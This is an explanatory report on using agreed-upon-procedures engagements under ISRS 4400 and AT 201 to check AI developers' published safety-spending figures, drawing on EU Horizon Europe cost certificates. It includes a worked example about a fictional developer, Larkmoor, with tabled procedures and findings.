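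Neither list is absolute, because context can make any term unclear. The PCAOB's AT 201 similarly rules out "general review", "limited review", "check" and "test" unless the procedures define them, yet one of its examples uses "verify". In that example, an accountant calculates the rate of return on an investment by an agreed formula and verifies that the percentage agrees with the one in a schedule. Recalculating a safety share is almost the same task. "Verify" causes little confusion where the formula and the schedule leave nothing to interpret, but much more in "verify the company's investment in safety".

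The IAASB's warning against reviewing cost allocations to see if they are "reasonable" applies to safety budgets. A cost allocation divides a shared cost among its uses. A developer makes one when it charges 40% of a research team's salaries to safety, or half of a training run, and many readers would like to know whether such charges are reasonable. Changing "review" to "inspect" would not settle what is reasonable, and replacing "reasonable" with "safety-related" would not help because that term is also disputed.

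The practitioner no longer needs suitable criteria before accepting the engagement, but because "safety" has no agreed definition, the procedures can't use the word as though everyone understood it in the same way. The word has to refer to a written classification rule that the practitioner can apply without relying on their own opinion.

The IAASB shows how this can work in its specimen reports, which concern a company's purchasing. The practitioner checks whether at least three firms from a list of pre-qualified contractors bid for each of the 37 contracts worth more than $25,000, without considering whether the purchasing was fair. Readers could object to the list or to the minimum of three bidders, but two accountants with the same records should get the same answer.

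Anthropic's 6% estimate excludes classifier compute and mixed work, and the first exclusion is easier to check than the second. If the log records classifier compute as a separate pool, a practitioner can compare the calculation with that record. To check the exclusion of mixed work, someone would have to judge whether each project also improved capabilities. For an AUP engagement, the developer would need to replace that judgment with a recorded fact, such as a field on the project approval form showing whether the results will go into a commercial model.

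These examples show how a practitioner might redraft some unacceptable requests.

| Request | Difficulty | Possible redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Review safety costs to determine if they are reasonable | "Review" suggests assurance, and "reasonable" has no fixed meaning | For each listed salary charge, recalculate the safety portion using the percentage in section 3 of the classification rule |
| Verify that the projects are genuine safety research | This calls for an opinion about research | For each listed project, compare the label in the job log with the category that the rule assigns to the topic on the approval form |
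| Discuss mixed projects with managers | It names neither the people nor the questions | Ask the manager named on each approval form whether the project's results went into a commercial model, and report the answer |
| Determine whether any difference is material | Readers have different thresholds | Report any difference of more than 0.1 percentage points |

The threshold in the last row is acceptable if the parties agree on it and the practitioner states it in the procedure's description. One of the IAASB's example reports uses a $100 tolerance for contract payments.

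A clear rule can still mislead readers. If a developer's rule classed all customer support software as safety work, a finding that "all 50 safety projects complied with the rule" would be accurate, but many readers would misunderstand it. Since descriptions must not be misleading, the practitioner could insist on a neutral name, such as "Category S projects", and attach the rule. The IAASB similarly suggests defining an unclear term in the report when a law prevents the parties from changing it.

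Making the rule easier to apply may also remove what readers care about. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition of capabilities activities proves hard to apply, companies could stop excluding "narrow safety activities" from the capabilities total. That would simplify a limit on capabilities compute, but it would leave nothing to measure in a report on safety spending. Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use compute labelled "non-capabilities" to make large capability gains, but every exception in an AUP report depends on that definition.

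Hiring an AI researcher would solve only part of the problem. The IAASB allows practitioners to use outside experts and gives the example of a chemist who measures toxins in grain. The chemist has an established method, but an AI researcher deciding whether a project "is safety" would be giving a professional opinion on a disputed question. The researcher would be more useful for reading technical records and matching them to categories in the rule. Some respondents worried that using experts would bring too much judgement into AUP work, and the IAASB replied that findings must still meet the conditions on objective wording. The practitioner also remains solely responsible for the findings, and might have to drop the procedure if they couldn't be involved closely enough in the expert's work to accept that responsibility.

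### Would another practitioner get the same answer?

Under the IAASB's test for a finding, different practitioners performing the same procedure should arrive at equivalent results. The wording in its 2018 draft was "the same results". "Equivalent" may allow differences in presentation, but hardly different answers.

Suppose a developer gives two practitioners descriptions of the same 100 research projects and asks each to identify the safety projects, but provides no written rule for deciding which projects count. Each practitioner picks 40.

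| | Second practitioner: safety | Second practitioner: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practitioner: safety | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| First practitioner: other | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 projects, which sounds respectable, but chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. If each had picked 40 projects at random, both would have chosen "safety" for about 16 projects (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and "other" for about 36 (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), so they would have agreed on about 52. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two people who sort the same items, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

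kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is only an illustration here, since it is not part of ISRS 4400 (Revised) and the IAASB sets no numerical pass mark. But a procedure that produces different results for a fifth of the projects would fail the test on any reasonable reading.

Both practitioners would report 40 safety projects, so their totals would not show that they had chosen different ones. The difference could appear once they counted compute. Suppose the 30 projects that both chose used 30,000 chip-hours, the 10 that only the first chose used 5,000, and the 10 that only the second chose used 30,000. Out of 1 million R&D chip-hours, the first practitioner would report a safety share of 3.5% and the second 6.0%.

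Now suppose the developer adopts a rule that counts a project as safety if its approval form lists one of six named topics and has a blank product release field. The practitioners then read two fields instead of interpreting the research. If each still picked 40 projects but they disagreed on only two, kappa would be about 0.96, and the two disagreements would probably come from misreading a form. Before accepting the engagement, a practitioner with doubts about a rule could run a small trial in which two colleagues label the same projects separately. Colleagues would agree even more often on a rule that counted every project whose name began with S, so high agreement would not make a rule good.

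AI labelling slightly complicates reproducibility. Dean and Larsen expect companies to classify workloads using both AI and human labelling. A second practitioner could repeat the AI's part only if the procedure fixed the model version, its instructions and the information it received. Even then, matching labels would show only that the model was consistent, not that it applied the rule correctly.

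### Who should hire the practitioner

The engaging party can be the developer, a regulator or another intended user, and several parties can engage the practitioner together. The choice of engaging party affects which procedures the practitioner is initially asked to perform.

A developer's management can easily provide records and knows where they are weak, but it would tend to propose recalculations and comparisons with its own classification rule. The board might ask harder questions, because directors may want to know whether management has given them accurate figures. They could ask the practitioner to list jobs that staff relabelled after the budget was set, or to compare this year's classification rule with last year's. The board is legally part of the developer, so the developer would still be both the engaging party and the responsible party.

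Dean and Larsen argue that publishing compute figures through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting would prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. If a report is designed for directors, the practitioner might restrict it to internal use. An internal report may be the best place to start for a developer that has never had its safety figure checked, since the board can correct the classification rule before anyone publishes a finding.

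An investor would usually start from its contract with the developer. If it had invested $500 million on condition that a tenth be spent on safety research, it would want the practitioner to trace payments to invoices and payroll, and the contract could define which costs counted. The investor would also need a contractual right to the developer's records, or the practitioner could not expect to get the necessary information. The IAASB notes that when the engaging party is not the responsible party, the procedures can include asking the responsible party for written statements. However, an investor is not always a dependable critic, because one that hopes to sell its shares soon may not welcome published exceptions.

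A regulator has the most reason to look for errors and could apply the same procedures to several developers, which would make their results easier to compare. With the right legal powers, it could also demand records. But laws often use words such as "adequate" or "appropriate", which an accountant can't turn into a finding without a further definition. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers first include compute disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. A regulator that wanted AUP reports on those disclosures would need to write, or at least approve, the classification rule before choosing the checks.

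Letting intended users approve the procedures would give a regulator or an investor some influence even if the developer hired the practitioner. The IAASB's two specimen reports have nearly the same procedures, although the regulator hires the practitioner in one and the company does in the other. In both, the reader is a regulator, and a written purchasing policy determines what counts as an exception. A safety spending figure published for the general public has no such reader or policy unless the developer arranges for them.

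## Cost checks on European research grants, where the funder defines the costs

The European Commission uses AUP reports to check whether grants from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, were spent on their intended purpose. A university or company with a large enough grant must submit a certificate on the financial statements (CFS), in which an accountant reports the results of predefined checks on the costs claimed. Despite its name, the certificate is an AUP report under ISRS 4400 (Revised).

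The threshold for needing a certificate is €430,000 of EU funding per beneficiary over the whole project, according to *Certificate on the Financial Statements (CFS) in Horizon Europe*, a guide from Austria's research funding agency, FFG. That total includes a flat 25% for overheads, so a beneficiary with €350,000 of fully funded staff costs would request €437,500 and need a certificate. The accountant would check only the €350,000, because flat rates and lump sums count towards the threshold but fall outside the report, as *The Certificate on Financial Statements (CFS) in Horizon Europe* (2024) explains. The threshold rises to €725,000 for organisations that the Commission rates as low-risk after auditing their internal controls, according to the Commission's *Systems and process audit procedure*.

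The beneficiary sends in the certificate with its final financial report and can charge the fee to the grant.

### Who writes the procedures

The Commission writes the terms of reference, the checklist of procedures and the report form, and the practitioner may not change them. The 1 March 2025 version of this template is an annex to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *Assessment of eligible costs and desk check control* (2026), a call for an accountant to check the Centre's own EU grant. The template covers several EU programmes and includes options for Horizon Europe. The Commission's humanitarian aid department, DG ECHO (2025), uses the same terms of reference.

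The beneficiary chooses the practitioner, signs the terms of reference and pays. Normally the party that hires the practitioner also acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate, but here the practitioner states in the report that the EU granting authority set them and determined that they were appropriate. The beneficiary may use its usual auditor if that auditor is independent. The Commission requires independence, although ISRS 4400 (Revised) does not.

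Each procedure refers to an article of the grant agreement, and the European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) explains the articles. Although the Commission had decades of practice as a funder, it was still making significant changes to the annotations in April 2023, nearly two years after publishing the first draft in July 2021. By then it described most of the articles on costs and record-keeping as stable.

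For each cost in the sample, the practitioner checks that the beneficiary paid it, recorded it in its accounts, incurred it during the project and declared it in the right budget category. To check the cost's purpose, the practitioner looks for a direct link between the cost and the activities in the project description, which is part of the grant agreement. Because the Commission has already approved that description, the practitioner checks whether the records connect a chemist, for example, to the project, and doesn't have to decide whether the chemist's work counts as "research".

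### From time records to findings

Staff are the largest cost in most research projects. The practitioner starts by randomly sampling 10% of the people whose costs the beneficiary declared, or ten people if that is more. If there are fewer than ten, the sample includes everyone.

For each employee in the sample, the practitioner inspects the contract, payslips and proof of at least two salary payments a year. The employee and a supervisor should have signed a monthly declaration of the days worked on the project, although another reliable time-recording system is acceptable. The practitioner then recalculates the cost:

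maximum declarable days = (215 / 12) × months employed × working-time factor

daily rate = personnel costs for those months / maximum declarable days

cost for the project = days worked on the project × daily rate

Suppose an engineer works full time throughout an 18-month reporting period and costs the employer €129,000. The maximum is 322.5 days, so the daily rate is €400. If the employer declares 100 days on the project, it claims €40,000. If the signed declarations support only 90 days, the recalculated cost is €36,000, and the practitioner reports an exception of €4,000.

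The full checklist has 144 numbered "standard findings", many of which apply only to certain programmes or types of cost. The practitioner answers YES, NO or N.A. (not applicable) to each. The practitioner answers NO if they did the check and could not confirm the finding, or if they could not do the check, for example because data were missing. This is stricter than ISRS 4400 (Revised) alone, which allows but does not require the practitioner to disclose that a planned procedure was not performed. For every NO, the practitioner reports the finding's number, the cost category, the amount affected (or "not quantifiable") and a factual explanation.

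A sample of ten can easily miss a problem. If ten of a project's 100 staff had faulty time records, a random sample of ten would include none of them about a third of the time, and the practitioner would correctly answer YES on every line about time records. A signed record can also be false. If an engineer spent March on a commercial product but signed for 20 days on the grant, the record would probably pass as long as the supervisor signed it too.

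### Turning vague conditions into numbers

An earlier version of the template was much looser. In NBA's *Memo technical objections to CFS Horizon Europe programme* (2023), the Dutch accountants' professional body advised accountants not to use that version. Its main objection was that different accountants could interpret the procedures differently, which would breach the conditions for accepting an AUP engagement. The Commission reworked the template in February 2024 and clarified the sampling rules in March 2025.

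| Subject | NBA's objection in 2023 | Template of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No sample size or method of selection | For staff, a random 10% with a minimum of ten people |
| Consultants' costs | No definition of "significantly different" from employees' costs | Up to 50% above the average daily rate for similar employees or 25% above the highest, whichever is lower |
| Purpose of a cost | Deciding whether a cost was necessary called for an opinion | A direct link to the project in the accounts or other documents |
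| Status of the report | Words such as "certify" suggested assurance | A title that identifies an AUP report, and a statement that the practitioner gives no opinion or assurance |

The limit on consultants illustrates the change. If similar employees cost €400 a day on average and €500 at most, the two ceilings are €600 (150% of the average) and €625 (125% of the maximum), so the practitioner applies the lower one, €600. The percentages are somewhat arbitrary, but two accountants with the same payroll data would get the same answer.

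The Commission has not removed every problem. In one standard finding, the practitioner confirms that "nothing came to our attention that could indicate a potential conflict of interest", the wording accountants use for the conclusion of a review. Another is that the beneficiary awarded subcontracts for the best value for money or the lowest price. The practitioner must also check for "reckless" spending, which the Commission defines partly as a failure to exercise care. NBA (2024) advised further changes after the rework.

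NBA also objected that practitioners did not have to report discrepancies that the beneficiary corrected before submitting its claim. These corrections may be one of the certificate's main benefits, since they keep funders from paying incorrect claims. But if practitioners don't report them, nobody can count how many errors the checks caught.

### What the Commission does with the findings

The practitioner reports facts, and the Commission uses them to decide whether the declared costs meet the conditions of the grant. A finding of NO therefore does not by itself make a cost ineligible. Under the grant agreement, the Commission can reject ineligible costs and recover money it has already paid.

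A beneficiary with a clean certificate can still face later, stronger checks. The Commission can audit the same costs, and the EU's anti-fraud office, public prosecutor and Court of Auditors keep their own rights of access.

### Errors that remain

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, tests a sample of research spending each year. Ufuk Avrupa's *European Court of Auditors has published its annual report* (2025), a summary from Turkey's Horizon Europe information service, gives the results for 2024. The Court examined 34 projects from Horizon Europe and 65 from the previous programme, Horizon 2020. It found measurable errors in 26 of the 99 projects, and 24 projects had errors in personnel costs.

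These results do not separate claims with a certificate from claims without one, so 26% is not the error rate of certified claims. Many of the claims may have had no certificate, because some beneficiaries fall below the threshold and large ones normally submit a certificate only with the final report, after making interim claims. The 26% also counts projects with any measurable error, however small, so it is a poor guide to the share of money affected.

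A fair test of the certificates would compare the amount of money in error in certified and uncertified claims of similar size. It could use beneficiaries just above and just below the €430,000 threshold, who probably differ little except in whether they need a certificate. The Court's results alone show that errors are common in a system that includes certificates, but not how many more there would be without them.

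Some beneficiaries declared estimated costs instead of actual ones, which a practitioner should notice when comparing the claim with payslips. Others charged the project for days when the person was absent. The Commission's checklist lists contracts, payslips and time records among the documents to inspect, but not leave records, so a practitioner could follow it faithfully and miss these absences.

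Four transactions failed the condition that a cost be connected with the project and necessary for it. In two of them, the beneficiary claimed for conferences that had no direct connection with the project or included unnecessary social activities. A practitioner might have caught the unrelated conferences by looking for a link to the project description. The social activities would be harder to catch, because the general checks in the current template do not separately mention necessity. Leaving out the judgement of whether a cost was necessary makes the procedures easier to repeat, but the Court still makes that judgement.

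Horizon Europe simplified how staff costs are calculated by replacing hourly rates with daily ones, but the Court found no significant difference between the two programmes in the eligibility of spending. In five of the 34 Horizon Europe projects, beneficiaries still used the old method or did not fully follow the new rules, and in three of those this led to an incorrect claim. A developer that revised its classification rule every year could expect similar mistakes from staff who had learned the previous version.

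Private companies have had particular trouble with the rules. More than half of the errors in the Court's 2018 audit involved payments to them, according to Science|Business' *EU auditors call for simpler payment rules in Horizon Europe*. In a €1.1 million claim from a small British healthcare company, the auditors found errors in nine of the ten items they examined. The Court thought overcomplicated rules might be partly responsible.

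The Commission's public response to the 2024 report did not specifically address certificates. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the report's "valuable insights" in The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other*. The Commission and the Court disagree mainly about how to estimate errors. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the Court works from a random sample and regards the Commission's lower estimates as minimum figures. The Court's latest estimate is that 3.8% of all EU spending in 2025 was in error, but this includes farm subsidies and regional aid, so it can't be applied to research grants.

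### What an AI developer could copy

The most useful idea to borrow is the project description. At the start of the year, a developer could give the practitioner a short description of each project it intended to count as safety work. At the end of the year, the practitioner would check whether the people charged to each project had worked on it and whether the computing jobs had been run for it. If the developer also published the descriptions, outside researchers could dispute whether the projects were safety work. This would prevent the developer from relabeling an ordinary product team in December after seeing that the total was too low, though it could still choose flattering projects at the start of the year.

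A developer could just as easily adopt signed monthly records, random samples of a fixed size, and numerical limits in place of words such as "significant". It could also accept the Commission's rule that a check the practitioner cannot complete counts as a NO. The report form has a space for the practitioner's fee, which a developer could disclose at no cost. Most of these features need only a decision by the developer and some extra record-keeping.

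The Commission's procedures would not cover everything in a safety share. A beneficiary claims an amount in euros, so the practitioner has no reason to check what else the organisation spent. A safety share also has a denominator, and a developer could raise the percentage by leaving a large training run out of total R&D compute. Compute from a developer's own chips is also hard to check, because no supplier sends an invoice for it. The closest category in Horizon Europe is internally invoiced goods and services, which an organisation produces and uses itself. NBA complained in 2023 that the Commission had not specified how accountants should check that category.

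The Commission's role is much harder to copy than its checklist. The Commission writes the cost rules, reads the findings and pays the grant, so a generous definition would cost it money. A developer that writes its own classification rule benefits from a generous definition, which makes its safety figure look better. The developer can also change the rule the following year, which a grant holder cannot do.

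The consequences of an overstatement also differ. The engineer's employer in the example above could lose €4,000. If a practitioner found that a developer had overstated its safety spending by $4 million, the developer would not owe a refund to any reader of the voluntary figure. It might correct the number and suffer some embarrassment, and it could decide not to commission a report the next year.

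An outside body could fill part of this gap. If a government or a foundation gave a developer $20 million for named safety projects, it could define the eligible costs, set the procedures and demand its money back, much as the Commission does. The certificate would cover only the $20 million, not the rest of the developer's safety budget. An industry group could write a common classification rule for whole budgets, which would at least stop each developer from choosing its own. But the group would have no money to recover and might depend on the developers for funding.

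The Commission is trying to rely less on cost checks. It wants to award at least half of Horizon Europe's call budget as lump sums by 2027, according to Ufuk Avrupa, although lump sums made up 15% of grants in 2024. A beneficiary with a lump sum does not have to justify each cost, and the Commission focuses on the content of the project instead. This removes much of the accounting, but someone then has to judge whether the researchers did the work. The Commission had not completed its technical reviews of finished lump-sum projects when the Court reported. In one Dutch biomedical project, it had paid in full even though the beneficiary had not reported some changes to the budget.

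## Writing the procedures: a worked example

Larkmoor AI, an invented developer, claims in its annual safety report that it spent $480 million on safety in 2026, or 8% of its $6 billion research and development spending. Its finance team keeps a one-page schedule to support the claim.

| Part of the claim | Amount | How Larkmoor calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of dedicated safety teams | $90m | Salaries and bonuses of 150 people |
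| Computing jobs tagged as safety | $240m | 100 million chip-hours at an internal rate of $2.40 |
| Security | $70m | Cost of protecting research systems and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Post-training | $80m | 20% of a $400m cost pool |
| Total | $480m | 8.0% of $6,000m |

A tag is a label that staff attach to a job in the computing log. Under Larkmoor's classification rule, a research project is safety work if its approval form names one of six listed topics and the product release field is blank. The rule has separate sections for security and for post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model responds to people, including what it refuses to do.

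Larkmoor hires an accountant in February 2027 for an engagement under ISRS 4400 (Revised). They agree that the purpose is to help readers see whether Larkmoor's records support the amounts in its claim and whether the company followed its own rule. Arithmetic checks alone would be too narrow for this purpose. They agree on ten procedures. The company and the findings are both fictional.

### The total and the rule

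| | Procedure and extent | Source record | Exception | Finding as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the R&D total in the schedule to the audited accounts. Compare all ledger accounts that hold the four parts of the claim with the list of accounts in the R&D line. | Audited 2026 accounts; general ledger | A difference of more than $0.5m, or any account outside the R&D line | Both amounts are $6,000.0 million. All 11 ledger accounts are in the R&D line. |
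| 2 | Inspect every version of the classification rule in force in 2026 or used for the schedule. List the date and approver of each version and every change in wording. | Document system, with version history | A version with no date or no approver | There are two versions. The chief financial officer approved version 1 on 12 January 2026 and version 2 on 9 November 2026. Version 2 has one change: the safety portion of post-training costs rises from 15% to 20% for the whole year. |

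Comparing the ledger accounts matters because a cost can be included in a percentage's numerator but missing from its denominator. Many companies book security as an administrative expense. If Larkmoor did, its $70 million would raise the safety total without being part of the R&D budget, which the total is supposed to be a share of.

Larkmoor publishes its amounts in whole millions, so a difference of up to $0.5 million could be rounding. Readers can therefore check the reason for the threshold.

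The November change to the rule added 5% of $400 million, or $20 million, to the claim. Under version 1, Larkmoor would have claimed $460 million, or 7.7%. The change is not an exception, because both versions have a date and an approver. Readers learn about it only because the procedure includes listing every change. If the procedure had been to "inspect the classification rule", the finding could have been "we inspected the classification rule", which would be true but give readers almost no useful information.

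### The computing jobs

Half of Larkmoor's claim depends on the computing log, so four of the ten procedures concern it.

| | Procedure and extent | Source record | Exception | Finding as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Observe an engineer export all 2026 R&D jobs. Add up the chip-hours tagged as safety, multiply by $2.40 and compare the result with the schedule. Recalculate the rate by dividing R&D computing costs by all R&D chip-hours. | Computing log; ledger; cost manual | A difference of more than $0.5m in the total or one cent in the rate | **Exception.** Jobs tagged as safety used 98.75 million chip-hours. At $2.40 an hour this is $237.0 million, which is $3.0 million less than the schedule. The finance director told us that the team prepared the schedule on 8 January 2027, before staff removed the safety tag from 19 jobs. The recalculated rate is $2.40 ($4,200 million divided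 by 1,750 million chip-hours). |
| 4 | List every change to or from the safety tag on 2026 jobs, from 1 January 2026 to the export on 15 February 2027. | Change history of the log | None; the report lists every change | Staff changed 326 jobs (9.0 million chip-hours) to safety and 86 jobs (1.5 million chip-hours) from safety. The 86 include 19 jobs (1.25 million chip-hours) changed on 20 January 2027. Appendix A lists all 412 changes. |
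| 5 | Compare the approval forms of 40 projects that have safety-tagged jobs with the rule. Take the 10 that used the most chip-hours and a random 30 of the other 150. | Project approval forms | A form with no listed topic, or with an entry in the product release field | All 40 forms name a listed topic and have a blank product release field. The 40 projects used 68.0 million of the 98.75 million chip-hours. |
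| 6 | Search the topic fields of all 1,240 R&D projects with no safety-tagged jobs for the six listed topics. Inspect the product release field on each match. | Project approval forms | A match with a blank product release field | 31 forms name a listed topic. All 31 have an entry in the product release field. |

The practitioner needs a common unit before adding up the hours, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes jobs on four types of chip, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and they suggest converting the hours into a single measure, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Larkmoor does this with a table of weights in its cost manual. The developer should fix the weights before the year starts, because otherwise it could increase its reported safety spending just by raising the weights of the chips its safety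 teams use.

The $2.40 rate also depends on how the company treats idle chips. Idle compute, as Dean and Larsen use the term, includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that are not yet in use. Larkmoor's ledger includes the cost of its idle chips, but the log has no hours for them, so the rate spreads that cost over the jobs that ran. A developer that left out the cost of idle chips would have a lower rate and a smaller dollar figure for the same safety work. The practitioner doesn't have to prefer either method, as long as the cost manual specifies one.

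Larkmoor's safety jobs used 5.6% of its R&D compute when measured in chip-hours instead of dollars (98.75 million out of 1,750 million). This is the figure to compare with Anthropic's estimate of 6% for itself, though the two companies' rules may differ.

The practitioner can report as a finding that the finance director gave this explanation for the missing $3 million, but not that the explanation is correct. Similarly, in one of the IAASB's specimen reports, the amounts a company paid contractors differed from the amounts in 26 of its 37 signed contracts. The practitioner reports that number and adds that management attributed all the differences to a 1% rise in sales tax. When someone gives such an explanation orally, the practitioner may ask for it in writing.

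Larkmoor's readers can check the director's word against the list of tag changes, which includes the 19 jobs. Those jobs used 1.25 million chip-hours, which at $2.40 each comes to exactly $3.0 million. Readers can make this check only because the list continues past the end of the year. Finance teams usually prepare annual figures in January, when someone might notice that a total looks low and start adding tags. A list that stopped on 31 December would have missed the honest correction in this example, as well as a dishonest one.

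The practitioner takes the ten largest projects before choosing the rest at random because project sizes vary widely. One training job in Dean and Larsen's sample log uses 96,000 chip-hours, as much as many small experiments combined. A purely random sample of 40 of Larkmoor's 160 safety projects might have covered a quarter of the chip-hours. By including the ten largest, the practitioner covers 69% for the same amount of reading.

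The practitioner also searches for safety projects that staff failed to tag. The search can cover all 1,240 untagged projects because it is a database query on a topic field with fixed options. If staff typed topics in their own words, the parties would have to agree on a list of search terms, and the search would miss a project described as "honesty" if the list had only "deception".

### Pay, security, post-training and the final percentage

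| | Procedure and extent | Source record | Exception | Finding as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Add up the 1,800 monthly payroll records of the 150 people in the schedule. Trace 60 randomly selected records to the person's team in that month and to the payment. | Payroll; personnel files; bank records | A difference of more than $0.5m in the total or $100 in a payment, or a person on another team | The records total $90.0 million. All 60 selected records agree with the personnel files and bank records. They total $3.1 million, or 3.4% of the pay in the schedule. |
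| 8 | Agree the security total to the ledger. Inspect the 25 largest invoices for date and cost centre. | Ledger; supplier invoices | A difference of more than $0.5m, or an invoice from outside 2026 or the research security cost centre | The ledger total is $70.0 million. All 25 invoices, which total $44.0 million, have 2026 dates and the code of the research security cost centre. |
| 9 | Agree the post-training cost pool to the ledger and recalculate 20% of it. Compare all job numbers in the pool with the jobs tagged as safety. | Ledger; rule, version 2; computing log | A difference of more than $0.5m, or a job in both lists | The pool is $400.0 million, and 20% of it is $80.0 million. No job is in both lists. |
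| 10 | Recalculate the total and the percentage with the amounts in the schedule, then with the amounts found in procedures 1 to 9. | Schedule; findings above | A percentage that differs from 8.0% by more than 0.1 percentage points | With the schedule's amounts, $480.0 million divided by $6,000.0 million is 8.00%. With $237.0 million for computing jobs, $477.0 million divided by $6,000.0 million is 7.95%. |

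Comparing the post-training jobs with the safety-tagged jobs guards against double counting. A job that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests could have a safety tag and also be in the post-training pool. Larkmoor would then count the job's full cost plus another fifth of it, even though each calculation was correct.

The payroll sample of 60 records is a compromise that would probably reveal widespread errors but could easily miss rare ones. If 5% of the 1,800 records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss all the wrong ones about 4% of the time. If 1% were wrong, it would miss them all about 54% of the time. The practitioner could print these percentages beside the finding, and the PCAOB's AT 201 expressly allows an explanation of sampling risk.

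Readers also need to know how the practitioner chose the sample. In one of the PCAOB's example reports, the accountant checks 50 customer balances, starting with the eighth on the list and taking every fifteenth after that. The sample makes up 9.8% of the total, which the report also states. A random sample is harder to anticipate than one taken at fixed intervals, but someone else can't repeat it unless the practitioner saves the list and the random numbers. The IAASB suggests recording details such as document dates and order numbers, which would let a colleague find the same 60 records.

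Thresholds can hide information even when everyone has agreed to them. In the same PCAOB example, 20 of the 140 customers who replied reported a different balance. The parties had agreed to treat differences below $300 as minor, and the accountant reports that the 20 differences were either minor or reconciled. A reader can't tell how many were minor or whether the minor ones all went in the same direction. Larkmoor's practitioner could avoid this by reporting the number and net total of any differences below the threshold, which would add at most one line to the report.

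### Wording the findings

A finding can go wrong even when the wording of the procedure is sound. These pairs all describe the same work on Larkmoor's records.

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The log supports $237.0 million, which is $3.0 million less than the schedule. | The log broadly supports the schedule. | Readers can't tell how large the difference is. |
| All 60 selected records agree with the personnel files and bank records. | Safety payroll costs appear to be accurate. | It extends the finding to 1,740 records that nobody traced. |
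| All 31 untagged projects with a listed topic have an entry in the product release field. | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that Larkmoor had omitted any safety projects. | This is the form of conclusion that accountants use in a review. |
| The safety portion of post-training costs rises from 15% to 20%. | Management refined the rule during the year. | "Refined" implies that the change was an improvement. |
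| The finance director told us that staff removed 19 tags after the team prepared the schedule. | The difference is due to routine tag corrections. | It turns the director's explanation into the practitioner's own. |
| $480.0 million divided by $6,000.0 million is 8.00%. | Larkmoor spent 8% of its R&D budget on safety. | It endorses the classification of every cost in the total. |

The PCAOB rejects similar wording in its own list of examples. If an accountant inspects a sample of shipping documents for dates after the year end and finds none, the report should say that no document in the sample had a later date, not that "nothing came to my attention." The first wording lets a reader see which documents the accountant inspected and what they contained, although many clients would probably regard the two as equivalent.

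The unacceptable versions in Larkmoor's case are mostly shorter and easier to read, so a practitioner may feel some pressure to use them when the client wants a sentence for a press release.

### Can a machine-learning expert classify the projects?

The check on Larkmoor's 40 projects depends on what its staff wrote on the approval forms. A researcher could enter "detecting deception" for a project whose main effect was to make a chatbot more persuasive. An accountant who read the technical plan might not notice, and under AT 201, interpreting documents outside the practitioner's professional expertise is an inappropriate procedure. A machine-learning expert could interpret the plan properly.

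The expert's task would still have to be factual. Suppose an annex to Larkmoor's rule lists, for each topic, the quantities that a qualifying experiment measures. For "detecting deception", one such quantity might be how often a model gives a false account of its own actions. The expert would read each technical plan and identify what the main experiment measures, and the practitioner would compare the answer with the annex. Two competent experts should nearly always give the same answer.

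This resembles the use of a translator in one of the IAASB's example reports, where five of the 37 contracts have bidding records in a foreign language. The practitioner therefore engages a translator before checking how many contractors bid. The translator doesn't decide whether the bidding met the company's policy.

A majority vote among experts on whether a project is safety research would still be an opinion, but there may be a way to report such opinions openly. The parties could name three researchers in the procedure and have the practitioner ask each of them the same question about each project. "All three researchers classed 27 of the 40 projects as safety research" would be a factual finding about their answers. It would also give readers an idea of how contested the label is. The practitioner would have to make clear that the researchers' views were not its own, and different researchers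 might well have answered differently.

In January 2026 the IAASB (2026) published amendments on the use of experts to several of its standards, following a change in the international code of ethics for accountants. For AUP work, they apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so they would cover Larkmoor's. ISRS 4400 (Revised) already required practitioners to evaluate an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, but it did not specify what to do if the expert fell short. The new paragraph 29A bars practitioners from using an expert's work if the expert lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or if threats to the expert's objectivity can't be eliminated or reduced to an acceptable level.

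Most firms presumably already turned away unsuitable experts. The accompanying guidance may be more demanding, since the IAASB notes there that ethical rules may also prohibit using an expert when the practitioner cannot determine whether the expert is suitable. An accountant who knows little about machine learning could easily be in that position. Publications and references would help. The practitioner could also give the candidate ten old projects whose main measurements are already known and check how many of those measurements the candidate identifies correctly.

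Objectivity may be harder to arrange, because many of the people who understand the training of frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that do it. A former Larkmoor engineer might still own its shares. An employee of a competitor has the opposite interest, and an academic might depend on Larkmoor for grants or free computing time. For assurance engagements, the IAASB requires practitioners to ask an external expert about interests and relationships that could threaten objectivity. It does not explicitly require this for AUP engagements, although the ethics code may demand something similar, and a practitioner should ask anyway. Under the IAASB's assurance guidance, the threat may be impossible to reduce if the expert played a significant role in preparing the information. In Larkmoor's case, this would probably rule out whoever drafted the topic list.

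Under the IAASB's definition, the expert can be a partner or staff member of the practitioner's firm, or an external individual or organisation. An AI model that sorts projects is not an individual or an organisation, so it seems to fall outside the definition. It would be better to treat the model as a tool, like a spreadsheet formula, and have a person take responsibility for its output.

Under AT 201, the specified parties must explicitly agree to a specialist's involvement, and the report must describe the specialist's help. The PCAOB's examples include a geologist who distinguishes between minerals and a doctor who explains diagnosis codes in patients' records, both of whom apply an established classification. AT 201 also prevents the practitioner from simply reading a specialist's report and repeating its findings, so Larkmoor could not obtain a study from a friendly laboratory and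 ask the accountant to pass on the results.

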